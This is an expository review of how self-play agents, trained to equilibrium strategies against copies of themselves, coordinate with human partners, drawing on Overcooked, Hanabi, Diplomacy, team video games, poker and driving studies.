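# Self-play equilibrium strategies and human partners: whether AI trained against itself coordinates well with people

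## Self-play, equilibrium and the games used to test them

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against or alongside copies of itself. This method has produced programs that beat the strongest human players at chess, Go and poker. It can also train a partner for a person. Two copies learn to do a task together, and then a person replaces one of them.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tried this with a cooking game. One of their kitchens, Coordination Ring, is a narrow loop in which two cooks carry things between opposite corners. For any given part of the job, the trained agent could usually work with a partner moving in only one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, while people went either way. When a person came from the other direction, the two kept colliding until the person gave way. Carroll and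 colleagues call this a speculative reading of play they watched, and they did not measure it. The habit probably did little harm in training, because the agent's partner was a copy with the same habit, and two cooks who both circle clockwise don't meet head-on.

An agent trained by self-play tends towards an equilibrium strategy, which is best if its partner plays the matching part. People may follow a different convention, make mistakes, or change their play as they learn. Experiments in Overcooked, Hanabi and Diplomacy examine whether such a strategy still works with people and, if it does not, what kind of training would help.

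### Policies, best responses and equilibria

A policy, or strategy, specifies how likely a player is to take each action in every situation the player can observe. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock is a policy, and so is playing each move with probability one third. A joint policy consists of one policy per player.

A best response is the policy that scores highest given what the other players do. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* that a best response can do very badly against anybody else. For example, "always paper" is the best response to "always rock", but it loses every round to "always scissors".

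In a Nash equilibrium every player's policy is a best response to the others', so no player gains by changing policy alone. In symbols, write $U_i(\pi)$ for player $i$'s average score under the joint policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{-i}$ for everyone else's part of it. Then $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \le U_i(\pi)$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two standard cases. Rock-paper-scissors has a single equilibrium, in which both players choose at random with equal chances. The "battle of the sexes", in which a couple would like to spend the evening together but one prefers opera and the other football, has an equilibrium where both go to the opera and another where both go to the football. (It also has a third, in which both randomise, and which pays them less.)

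Rock-paper-scissors is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The opposite is a common-payoff game, which is fully cooperative because all players receive the same reward. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a very small common-payoff game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, both get 1 point. Otherwise, both get nothing. Both players pulling lever three is a Nash equilibrium, and the same is true for each of the other nine levers.

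Each of those ten arrangements is a convention, like driving on the left: it is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it succeeds only if the partners share it. Off-equilibrium play is play that departs from the equilibrium an agent was trained for, whether through a different convention, an error or learning. It isn't always a mistake. The person who came round the kitchen the other way was playing off-equilibrium but did nothing wrong.

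### What self-play optimises

For a two-player common-payoff game, Hu and colleagues write the self-play objective as

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi^1, \pi^2), \qquad J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

Here $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' halves of the joint policy, $r_t$ is the shared reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can give later rewards less weight. The goal is to find the pair of policies that earns the most reward, on average, when the two play together. Training adjusts both halves at once, and the formula has no term for an outside partner.

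When an agent trains by self-play in a two-player zero-sum game, each copy learns to increase its own return against the other's current policy. The copies have no joint score to increase because their returns always sum to zero.

Suppose that in each round of self-play, each player computes an exact best response to the other's previous policy. The thesis *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves that if the policies ever stop changing, they form a Nash equilibrium. This is because each policy is a best response to the other player's previous policy, so once the policies stop changing, they are best responses to each other. People often summarise this by saying that self-play "converges to an equilibrium", which leaves out these conditions.

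But the sequence need not stop. In Matching Pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The matcher switches to whatever the opponent showed last, the opponent switches away, and this cycle repeats forever. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) reports this oscillation when an agent trains only against its latest version. The equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails at random, so a learner that always responds with one definite coin never settles there. One remedy is fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past policies. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the players' strategies over time then converges to a Nash equilibrium.

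Nearly every agent in this literature uses deep reinforcement learning, which weakens the guarantee further. A neural network replaces the table of policies, and many small adjustments from sampled games replace the exact best response. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) prove convergence only for two-player zero-sum games, and only for the exact tabular form of their algorithm, which has a separate entry for every state. They have no such proof for the neural-network version they run, and the underlying methods have no guarantees outside two-player zero-sum games and a few other special classes.

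It is also hard to check how close a finished training run is to an equilibrium. The usual measure is exploitability, which is how much players could gain by switching to a best response, and is zero at a Nash equilibrium. Computing it requires finding a best response, which is intractable in a game as large as Stratego, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Low exploitability also doesn't guarantee payoffs close to those at equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a game with one Nash equilibrium and another pair of policies from which no player could gain more than one point by switching, and the rewards at the two are very different.

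In a common-payoff game, any pair of policies that maximises $J$ is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who could gain by switching alone would raise $J$ for both. But a Nash equilibrium need not maximise $J$. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) give the example of players who never deliberately communicate and who ignore whatever the others tell them. No player gains by starting to communicate, because nobody listens, or by starting to listen, because nobody is deliberately communicating. Agents that learn by small independent changes can find it hard to leave this poor equilibrium.

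A run that avoids such traps and finds the highest possible $J$ has still found only one maximum, and complicated games often have several. The lever game has ten, each worth 1 point. So saying that a cooperative agent has reached an equilibrium means, at most, that it plays well with the partner from its own training run.

### Partners from outside the training run

Cross-play tests whether agents can coordinate with partners they did not train with. Researchers train several agents separately, often with the same method but different random starting points, and then pair them with one another. If two agents have each settled on a lever by chance, each scores 1 with its own copy, but the two have a one-in-ten chance of choosing the same lever. Hu and colleagues treat cross-play as an easy first screen, because agents that cannot coordinate with others trained by the same method are unlikely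 to coordinate with people.

Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with a new partner without having practised together. In the broad sense, that partner can be anyone, including a person who has never heard of the agent's training method. Hu and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which independent designers may agree on a training method but not on the resulting strategies, and their agents then meet once. In the related problem of ad hoc teamwork, an agent can usually learn about its partners during play, whereas a strictly zero-shot agent keeps a fixed policy.

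Since human players are slow and expensive to recruit, much of the testing uses models of them. Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. If cooks in the recordings who are holding an onion in front of a half-full pot nearly always drop it in, the model gives that action a high probability in that position. A human proxy is a model trained on human games that stands in for a person in tests. Carroll and colleagues divided their recordings in two and cloned one model from each part. They trained the agent with the first model and used the second as the proxy, so the agent was tested with a partner it had not trained with. Such a proxy has a fixed policy, while real players start to anticipate an agent's habits within a single game.

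### Overcooked

The research version of Overcooked simplifies a commercial video game about cooking under time pressure. Two cooks move around a small grid. At each timestep, a cook can step up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact" with whatever is in front of them. To make a soup, the players put three onions in a pot, let it cook for 20 timesteps, put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. Carroll and colleagues scored teams on their total over 400 timesteps.

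Their five kitchens put different demands on a pair. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is closer to some stations than others, and a good team divides the work accordingly. Coordination Ring is the loop where the collisions happened. Forced Coordination separates the jobs so that neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, it is more efficient to pass onions across the counter than to carry them around it, though this is not obvious.

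Both cooks see everything and want the same thing, so the remaining problem is who goes where and who does which job. Suppose a soup is ready and a second pot still needs an onion. The person is better placed to bring the onion but is plainly reaching for a dish. An agent that keeps to the ideal plan, in which the person turns back for the onion, will also go for a dish. Both cooks are then bringing dishes for one soup, and nobody is filling the second pot.

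### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, though most experiments with people use two. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so players see their partner's cards but not their own. The cards come in five colours and are ranked 1 to 5. The players try to build one stack per colour in rising order, and they score a point for each card placed correctly, up to a maximum of 25.

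On each turn a player does one of three things:

- give a hint, which names a colour or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches it
- discard a card
- play a card, without necessarily knowing what it is

Each hint uses one of eight information tokens. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers one. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card out of order, and the game ends if it loses all three. Otherwise, the game ends when all the stacks are complete, or when each player has taken one last turn after the deck runs out.

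Papers differ on what a team scores after losing its third life. Bard and colleagues follow the published rules and give it zero, while Hu and colleagues let it keep the points it had. Average scores under the two conventions are not directly comparable, especially for teams that often lose all three lives.

Bard and colleagues count at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to spell out the colour and rank of all 25 cards the players hope to play. Good teams therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. If a player learns only that one particular card is red when the red 1 would be playable, the player may reason that the partner had little cause to mention the card unless it was the red 1, and play it. Another pair could use the same hint to mean "hold on to this card". Either convention can work, but a player who reads the hint by the wrong one may lose a life or a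 card that the team needed. Hanabi therefore isolates the problem of agreeing on what signals mean when each player knows something the other does not.

### No-press Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each of whom runs a European power at the start of the twentieth century. The map has 75 provinces, of which 34 are supply centres, and a player who controls 18 supply centres wins outright. In each movement phase, players write orders for their units in private and then reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, support another unit, or help carry an army across water. In no-press Diplomacy, players may not send each other messages.

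All units have equal strength, so support decides most contests. In an example from Anthony and colleagues, France orders its unit in Paris into Burgundy, and Germany orders its unit in Munich there too. The units bounce, and neither gets in. If a French unit in Marseille supports the move from Paris, France wins two to one. But if Italy attacks Marseille from Piedmont in the same turn, the support fails and the units bounce again. Italy has then helped Germany hold off France, although the two could not communicate beforehand.

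If the surviving players agree to a draw, they share the victory. Bakhtin and colleagues use sum-of-squares scoring, in which a player with $C_i$ supply centres receives $C_i^2 / \sum_j C_j^2$. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get about 66%, 23% and 11%. The shares always add up to one, so the average score across the seven seats is one seventh, or about 14%.

Only one player can win outright, but a player who gets no help will rarely come close. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes cooperation as "almost essential" to victory. Players can support anyone's units, and two neighbours can both profit at the expense of a third. Unlike the other two games, Diplomacy therefore requires players to choose partners among their rivals and judge how long each partnership will last. In no-press Diplomacy, players can communicate only through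 their orders. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how players propose an alliance by supporting someone's move, or declare war by massing units on a border. Where the rules permit impossible orders, players use those as messages too. For example, Russia can suggest that France attack England by ordering a unit nowhere near London to support an English army in Paris moving there.

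## Why an equilibrium strategy protects against an opponent but not with a partner

Self-play programs have beaten experts at games such as Go after training only against copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues attribute this success to the games being competitive. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average score against any opponent, but there is no such guarantee when the other player is a partner.

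### The guarantee against an opponent

Let $u(x, y)$ be the agent's average payoff when it plays policy $x$ and its opponent plays $y$. The opponent's payoff is then $-u(x, y)$. Take a Nash equilibrium $(x^*, y^*)$. The agent cannot gain by switching alone, so $u(x, y^*) \le u(x^*, y^*)$ for every $x$. The opponent cannot gain by switching either. Since any gain for the opponent is a loss for the agent, no switch by the opponent can bring the agent below $u(x^*, y^*)$. Together:

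$$u(x, y^*) \le u(x^*, y^*) \le u(x^*, y) \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

The middle term is the value of the game, $v$. The right-hand inequality gives the minimax guarantee that an agent playing $x^*$ averages at least $v$ against any opponent, whether a champion or someone pressing keys at random. The left-hand inequality shows that no other policy can guarantee more, because an opponent who plays $y^*$ holds every policy to an average of $v$ or less.

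An opponent's mistakes never hurt an equilibrium player on average, though they may not help it much. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

A similar guarantee holds when training stops short of an exact equilibrium. Suppose training ends at a pair of policies where neither player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own policy. The agent then averages at least $v - 2\varepsilon$ against any opponent, because its payoff against its training partner is at most $\varepsilon$ below $v$, and a different opponent can lower that by at most another $\varepsilon$.

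Nor does it matter which equilibrium the agent has learned. Suppose one training run ends at $(x, y)$ and another at $(x', y')$. Then

$$u(x', y') \ge u(x, y') \ge u(x, y) \ge u(x', y) \ge u(x', y').$$

Each step holds because neither player at an equilibrium can gain by switching alone. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all four payoffs are equal. Since $x$ guarantees the agent at least that payoff and $y'$ prevents it from getting more, $x$ and $y'$ also form an equilibrium. Equilibrium strategies in these games are therefore interchangeable, so an agent never has to find out which equilibrium its opponent chose.

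### The same inequality with a partner

In a common-payoff game, both players receive $u(x, y)$. The partner still cannot gain by switching alone, but the partner's gain would now be the agent's gain as well, so the inequality turns round:

$$u(x^*, y) \le u(x^*, y^*) \quad \text{for all } y.$$

An agent playing its equilibrium strategy $x^*$ averages at least the equilibrium score against any opponent, but at most that score with any partner. If the partner departs from its own equilibrium strategy, the score stays the same or falls, and the definition of equilibrium does not limit how far it can fall.

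Partners' equilibrium strategies are also not always interchangeable. In the lever game, a player who has learned to pull lever three and a partner who has learned to pull lever seven score nothing together, although each plays one half of an equilibrium. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) call two conventions incompatible when combining one player's strategy from the first with the other player's strategy from the second does not give an equilibrium.

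Carroll and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two small game trees. In each, the agent goes left or right, then the person does, and the agent plans as if the person will play perfectly. In the competitive tree, the agent goes right, expecting 3 points because a perfect opponent would then go left. The person goes right by mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the agent goes left because a perfect partner would then go right, for a score of 8. The person goes left by mistake, and the score is 1, the lowest in the tree. The competitive agent had planned for the reply that was worst for it, so a mistake could only raise its score, while the cooperative agent had planned for the best reply, so a mistake could only lower it.

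### Conventions, errors and learning

The person in that second tree blunders, but people also depart from an agent's equilibrium when they play well by another convention or change their play as the game goes on. The agent would need to know something different in each case. Carroll and colleagues' informal observations of Overcooked include an example of each.

In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. An agent could stand waiting for its partner to deliver a soup from the top pot while the partner was filling the bottom one. The agent was following a different convention from the person's, and a few observations of the person's habits might have been enough to correct the mismatch.

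To handle a partner's errors and slowness, an agent needs to estimate how often people go wrong and how late they tend to be. Knowing which pot a person prefers would not help with this. Carroll and colleagues also built a planning agent that computes the best joint plan for both cooks, takes the first step, looks at what its partner did and replans. Its score fell sharply when it was paired with a human proxy instead of a copy of itself. Much of the drop seemed to come from timing, because the agent planned for a partner who moved optimally and the proxy, like the people it imitated, was much slower.

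A human partner can learn to work around the agent's habits. In Cramped Room, self-play agents carrying a soup always stepped right and then down, even when a person stood in the way in the top right corner. People worked this out during the game and kept clear. The team's score recovers then, but only because the person does all the adjusting. If both players adjust, they can switch conventions at the same moment and fail to coordinate again, like two people sidestepping in a corridor.

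### Situations that training never reaches

The clockwise-circling agent's self-play score does not depend on what it would do if it met its partner head-on. A Nash equilibrium also places almost no constraint on that behaviour, requiring only that no player could gain by steering the game there. If the agent is a neural network, its training includes few or no examples of the situation, so its output there is whatever it happens to carry over from other situations.

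Lerer and Peysakhovich use a stricter definition of equilibrium, in which each policy must be a best response from every state, including states that normal play never reaches. They note that these equilibria are harder to learn than ones that only have to hold in the states the players visit.

The exact equilibrium strategy $x^*$ averages at least $v$ against every opposing policy, so it must hold up even against attacks that no equilibrium opponent would try. A network that only approximates $x^*$ has no such guarantee in positions that never arose when it played copies of itself.

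The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a refinement called trembling-hand perfection. It assumes that players' hands tremble, so that at every decision each action has at least a tiny probability, whatever the player intends. Every situation then comes up occasionally, so an equilibrium policy has to act sensibly in all of them. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of the equilibria of such games as the trembles shrink to zero.

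Requiring trembling-hand perfection would rule out an agent that permanently stops cooking after one dropped onion when continuing would earn more. It would not settle which convention to follow, because pulling lever three remains the best choice when the partner almost always pulls lever three, and the same holds for lever seven. It would not prepare an agent for frequent errors, because the assumed error rate shrinks to zero. The errors are also assumed to be independent, so an agent that treats a person's unfamiliar convention as a series of slips will keep predicting that the person is about to return to the plan.

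Carroll and colleagues' planning agent comes close to testing this. It can compute a near-optimal joint plan from any position, so it doesn't need to have trained in that position. It still did far worse with the human proxy than with itself. They could run the planner in only two kitchens, but the result suggests that experience of more situations would not be enough if the agent still wrongly predicts what its partner will do.

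### Avoidable and unavoidable loss

Even a perfectly informed agent cannot always match the self-play score when its partner is a person. A small common-payoff game shows how to work out how much of the shortfall better training could remove. Each player chooses A, B or C, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
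| Agent chooses B | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Agent chooses C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Self-play has taught the agent to choose A, which earns 10 with its copy. With a person who picks A or B by tossing a coin, the agent averages only 5. Its best response would have been C, which earns 6, the highest average any policy can reach with this person. Of the 5 points lost relative to self-play, 4 were therefore unavoidable and 1 was avoidable.

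In general, let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\hat\pi$ the training partner's and $h$ the person's. Write $J$ for the average joint score. Then

$$J(\pi, \hat\pi) - J(\pi, h) = \underbrace{J(\pi, \hat\pi) - \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', h)}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', h) - J(\pi, h)}_{\text{avoidable}}.$$

The avoidable part is never negative, but the unavoidable part can be if self-play has converged to a poor equilibrium and the person's policy makes a better score possible.

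Trembling-hand perfection would not have led the agent to C. With a partner who chooses only A or B, A beats C whenever the partner chooses A more than six times in ten, so A remains the better choice if the partner only rarely deviates from it. C paired with the coin-tosser is also a Nash equilibrium, since the person's choice makes no difference once the agent has chosen C. But that pair scores only 6, and training that maximises the score of a pair of copies will lead to A or B if it can reach them.

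Carroll and colleagues estimated how much of the self-play agents' drop in score with a human proxy was avoidable in Overcooked. They trained a "gold standard" agent directly with the proxy used in the test. This agent and the proxy scored less than two self-play copies did together, which the researchers attributed to the proxy's mistakes. But they scored well above the self-play agents paired with the same proxy, so much of the drop was avoidable. If the gold-standard agent was not quite a best response to the proxy, the avoidable share was even larger.

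The formula assumes that $h$ stays fixed. Suppose instead that the game lasts ten rounds and the person copies the agent's previous choice from the second round on. An agent that keeps choosing A averages 5 in the first round and earns 10 in each of the other nine, for a total of 95. An agent that keeps choosing C, the best response to the person's opening behaviour, earns only 60.

Whether a shortfall is unavoidable also depends on what the agent can learn about the person. Suppose half of all people always choose A and the other half always choose B. An agent that meets a stranger once faces the same problem as with the coin toss, and can average at most 6. In a second round with the same person, it can match the person's first choice and earn 10.

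### Using a few observations to choose the equilibrium

Lerer and Peysakhovich propose a remedy for agents that have learned the wrong convention. Their method, observationally augmented self-play, starts from a small set $\mathcal{D}$ of recorded situations and actions from the group that the agent will join. Every simulated player $i$ then learns to increase

$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s).$$

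The first term is the ordinary reward from self-play. The second is larger when the policy gives a high probability to the action $a$ that a member of the group took in situation $s$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The method needs few records because it assumes that the group is already playing some equilibrium. There are far fewer equilibria than possible policies, so a few actions may be enough to identify the group's equilibrium, and self-play learns the rest of the policy.

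One test is a traffic game in which ten agents cross a grid to reach their goals and lose points for collisions. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and an agent placed in a group with the opposite convention did badly. Self-play augmented with 20 observations, two for each agent, learned the correct side. Behaviour cloning from the same observations could not produce a competent driver.

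The method can also find an equilibrium that self-play alone misses. In a hunting game, two players earn 5 points each if they step on a stag at the same moment, or 1 point for a plant that either can collect alone. Agents trained by ordinary self-play did not learn to hunt together in any run, because hunting earns few points while the partner is still unskilled. Agents trained by augmented self-play often did learn to, given a moderate number of observations from a pair that hunted. All the partners in these experiments were trained, simulated agents, so the assumption that partners play an equilibrium was close to true by construction.

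Carroll and colleagues object to that assumption because people make mistakes and need not be at any equilibrium. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, the simulated partners also learn to increase their reward, so training tends to remove any errors they pick up from the records. For example, an agent could learn from the records which pot people use, then practise with simulated cooks who use that pot at full speed. Carroll and colleagues' cloned model keeps its errors because it stays fixed while the agent trains. Lerer and Peysakhovich's assumption seems reasonable for a settled custom such as driving on the left, but it is harder to defend for strangers in their first few minutes of an unfamiliar cooking game.

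### Team games and poker

Some agents trained without human data have nevertheless appeared to play well alongside people. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes 30 agents trained together on Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to take each other's flags within five minutes. Each game had a new map, with teammates and opponents drawn from the group. This training differed from plain self-play because an agent could not rely on the habits of one teammate or the layout of one map.

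In Jaderberg and colleagues' tournament, a pair of people captured 16 fewer flags per game, on average, than a pair of agents. A person beat two agents only when teamed with an agent, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning. Jaderberg and colleagues take these wins as a sign that the agents can cooperate with teammates they have never met, but the evidence is weak because a strong player improves almost any team. The agents reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds and hit 80% of their shots, compared with 559 milliseconds and 48% for people. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to human levels, the agents still won more often than people did, so aim does not fully explain their advantage. The rest could come from navigation or strategy as easily as from teamwork. Carroll and colleagues raise the same doubt about both this game and Dota 2, another team video game.

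The agents did much better as opponents. Two professional game testers, who were free to talk to each other, practised against a fixed pair of agents for twelve hours but won only 25% of games. Play between two teams with opposed interests resembles a two-player zero-sum game, and in that setting the testers could learn to exploit the agents only to a limited extent.

Dota 2 is a contest between teams of five. OpenAI (2019) announced that its OpenAI Five system had beaten the world champions, OG, in two straight games, and said that it had also "discovered a rudimentary ability to be a teammate with humans". TechCentral reported that the company presented a version at the event that let people and agents play on the same side. A mixed team that can finish a game has shown some compatibility, but evidence of coordination would require comparing these agents with equally skilled ones that ignored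 their human teammates.

Six-player poker is a different kind of exception. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) reports one of the successes usually credited to self-play, yet the minimax guarantee no longer applies with six players. One opponent's blunder may hand chips to another opponent and leave the agent worse off, and equilibrium strategies need not be interchangeable. The method probably still works because poker gives players little reason to cooperate. The rules forbid collusion, and no player needs another to carry out part of a plan. The result is therefore good evidence about play against several rivals, but almost no evidence about play with partners.

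### Self-driving agents

Driving is a harder case for the theory because road users have to coordinate. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without human data. The policy beat the previous best systems on three benchmarks, but no live person took part. Two of the benchmarks start from recorded human driving, but rule-based driver models moved the other vehicles, in one case along paths that people had driven. The often-quoted figure of 17.5 years of driving between incidents comes from traffic made up entirely of copies of the policy, with their settings adjusted to put safety first.

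The training also differed from plain self-play in two ways that matter for coordination. The reward favoured staying in lane and penalised running red lights and stop signs, so the designers supplied several human conventions that the agents would otherwise have had to invent. Each simulated driver also had its own randomly weighted mixture of rewards, hidden from the others. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run lights, and a few would drive against the traffic, so an agent could not count on its partners behaving as it would.

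That variety may have mattered more than the amount of training. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tracked self-play driving agents over 100 billion training steps, comparing their collisions when they drove among copies of themselves and in rule-based traffic. Longer training did not close the gap, and the paper suggests randomised rewards as a promising way to do so.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained driving agents with little help from designers. The agents gained a point for reaching the destination and lost one for a collision or for leaving the road. Among replays of recorded human traffic, the agent trained only by self-play caused a collision in 2.1% of scenarios. A second version, also trained to stay close to a model that imitated 30 minutes of human driving, caused one in 0.7%. However,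 it left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, compared with 0.6% for the first, and the two completed almost the same share of drives without any incident. The replayed cars could not brake or swerve in response to the agent, so the test measures how well an agent fits in with human habits, but not how human drivers would adjust to it.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, studied the conventions that self-play agents develop. They trained smaller models on a map of Tartu in Estonia, with randomised rewards but none for giving way. They set up 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. No cars collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road, and hiding the line that marks who should yield changed the outcome only once. The agents had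 a workable way of deciding who goes first, but it differed from the traffic code. When the policy drove among rule-based cars in another simulator, it sometimes pulled out to overtake, met an oncoming car and stopped, and then neither vehicle made way.

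## Overcooked: self-play agents paired with people in a cooking game

None of the driving tests involved live people. Carroll and colleagues paired their agents with 60 people in the cooking game, after a longer series of tests with a human proxy. They concluded that self-play agents do badly with people because the agents play as if their partner were another copy of themselves. Later researchers have questioned this explanation more than the scores. The agents may instead have done badly because they met too few situations in training to cope with new ones.

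### Recording and cloning people

Two of the five kitchens, Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, mainly test whether two cooks can move around without blocking each other. The other three mainly test whether they can plan the work together. Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kitchen and used it only there.

To learn how people play, the researchers recruited pairs through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded games of about 1,200 timesteps. They discarded pairs who scored less than roughly what one person could score alone, which in Cramped Room meant under 220 points. That left about 16 games per kitchen, from 12 in Forced Coordination to 17 in Asymmetric Advantages. The cloned models therefore imitate pairs who cooperated at least a little, and the records exclude the weakest partners an agent might meet.

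Each cloned model is a small neural network. The researchers did not expect it to learn from the full grid with so little data, so they gave it 64 hand-picked features, such as the positions of the nearest onion, dish and half-full pot relative to the cook. The models sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a hand-written rule that makes a model act at random after three timesteps in the same position.

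The researchers trained five versions of each model and chose one training model and one proxy per kitchen by hand. They preferred a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training model, because they expected real people to outscore an imitation of them. When paired with themselves, most of the models for the first three kitchens scored about as well as an average person. Those for Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit scored much lower, so the proxy results from these two kitchens are weaker evidence about people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) reports that even in the first three kitchens, the models do not cover all the ways the recorded people divided cooking and delivering.

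### Agents built for copies and agents built for people

Carroll and colleagues compared three agents that learn or plan without human data. The self-play agent trained with a copy of itself. Population-based training had three agents practise with one another, and at intervals the algorithm replaced the worst with a copy of the best and slightly altered the copy's training settings. The researchers thought these agents might coordinate better with people because they had trained with more than one partner. The planning agent worked out a joint plan for both cooks.

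The simplest agent that uses human data is the cloned training model itself. It is trained to copy what people do, not to maximize the score.

The agent at the centre of the study, PPO_BC, learns to score points with that cloned model as its partner. PPO stands for proximal policy optimisation, the reinforcement learning algorithm that also trained the self-play agent, and BC for behaviour cloning. If $\hat h$ is the cloned model, PPO_BC aims for

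$$\pi_{BC} = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \hat h).$$

Since $\hat h$ stays fixed, unlike a self-play copy, the algorithm can treat the partner as part of the environment, like a pot that takes 20 timesteps to cook. It learns an approximate best response to the cloned model, which should work well with real people to the extent that they behave like the model.

When an agent trained with a competent cloned cook from the start, it often never learned to cook and let its partner earn all the points. In four kitchens, the researchers therefore began with pure self-play and gradually switched to the cloned partner. Forced Coordination did not need this, because an agent that does nothing there earns nothing.

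### Scores with the human proxy

The researchers trained each learning agent five times and averaged its score over 100 games with the proxy. The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with themselves, but with the proxy they struggled to match even the imitation agent, which had never been trained to score points. PPO_BC did better with the proxy than both, and the imitation agent usually scored between PPO_BC and those two.

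The proxy's poor cooking cannot explain all of this, because the gold-standard agent, which trained with the test proxy, did far better with the same partner. PPO_BC and the gold-standard agent learned in the same way from different halves of the recordings, so Carroll and colleagues attribute the remaining difference between them to how PPO_BC's human model differs from the proxy.

That difference hurt a planner much more. Carroll and colleagues built one that plans around a given human model. It did well when that model was the proxy itself, but when it planned around the training model and was then paired with the proxy, the two cooks often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. The test exaggerates the danger, because the researchers had removed all randomness from the human models to keep the computation manageable, so the pair could not escape a standoff by chance. But it shows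 that a human model can be good enough to learn from without being accurate enough for a planner to rely on completely.

However, from one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, a mixed team of agent and proxy outscored a pair of agents. Carroll and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trouble learning the proxy's role. Weak play by the agents may therefore explain some of the apparent coordination problems in these experiments.

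### Sixty people

For the user study, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people aged 20 to 59, again through Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five kitchens in a fixed order with only one type of agent (self-play, population-trained or PPO_BC). This between-subjects design meant nobody could carry over habits learned with a different agent. But each agent was paired with only about 20 people, so a few good players in one group could shift its average.

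PPO_BC scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. The effect of agent type was significant in an analysis of variance (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), which tests whether the groups' averages differ by more than chance would explain. In follow-up comparisons, PPO_BC outscored self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01). In some kitchens, a person paired with PPO_BC outscored pairs of people.

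PPO_BC's advantage over self-play is less secure than these figures suggest. The researchers removed 41 games from the analysis. In some, the person did nothing or the recording was too short. In many others, the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to find out what would break it. The removals were spread fairly evenly across the three agents (11 games with self-play and 15 with each of the others), but the researchers decided who counted as uncooperative after seeing the data. With those games included, PPO_BC still beat population-based training at p < .01, but the p-value for the comparison with self-play rose to .06. The test also treated each game as a separate observation, although the same person played up to five of them, and this tends to make p-values too small.

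Still, the agents rank in the same order with people as with the proxy, though the differences are smaller. Carroll and colleagues guess that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the proxy cannot do. PPO_BC gains less from this because its partner has less to work around. Another reason is that PPO_BC had practised with a human model much closer to the proxy than to a stranger, since the model and the proxy are the same kind of network, fitted to recordings from the same group of players. The differences may also be smaller because the researchers improved their training settings after the user study and reran only the simulations, so the agents paired with people were not quite the same as those paired with the proxy.

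To test their explanation more directly, Carroll and colleagues measured how well each model predicted what people did in the games with agents. The self-play and population-trained agents predicted poorly, often giving a very low probability to the action the person took, so an agent that learns to suit its own copy is in effect learning to suit a bad model of a person. The cloned models predicted much better overall, but not in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, and the researchers use this to explain PPO_BC's weaker results in those two layouts.

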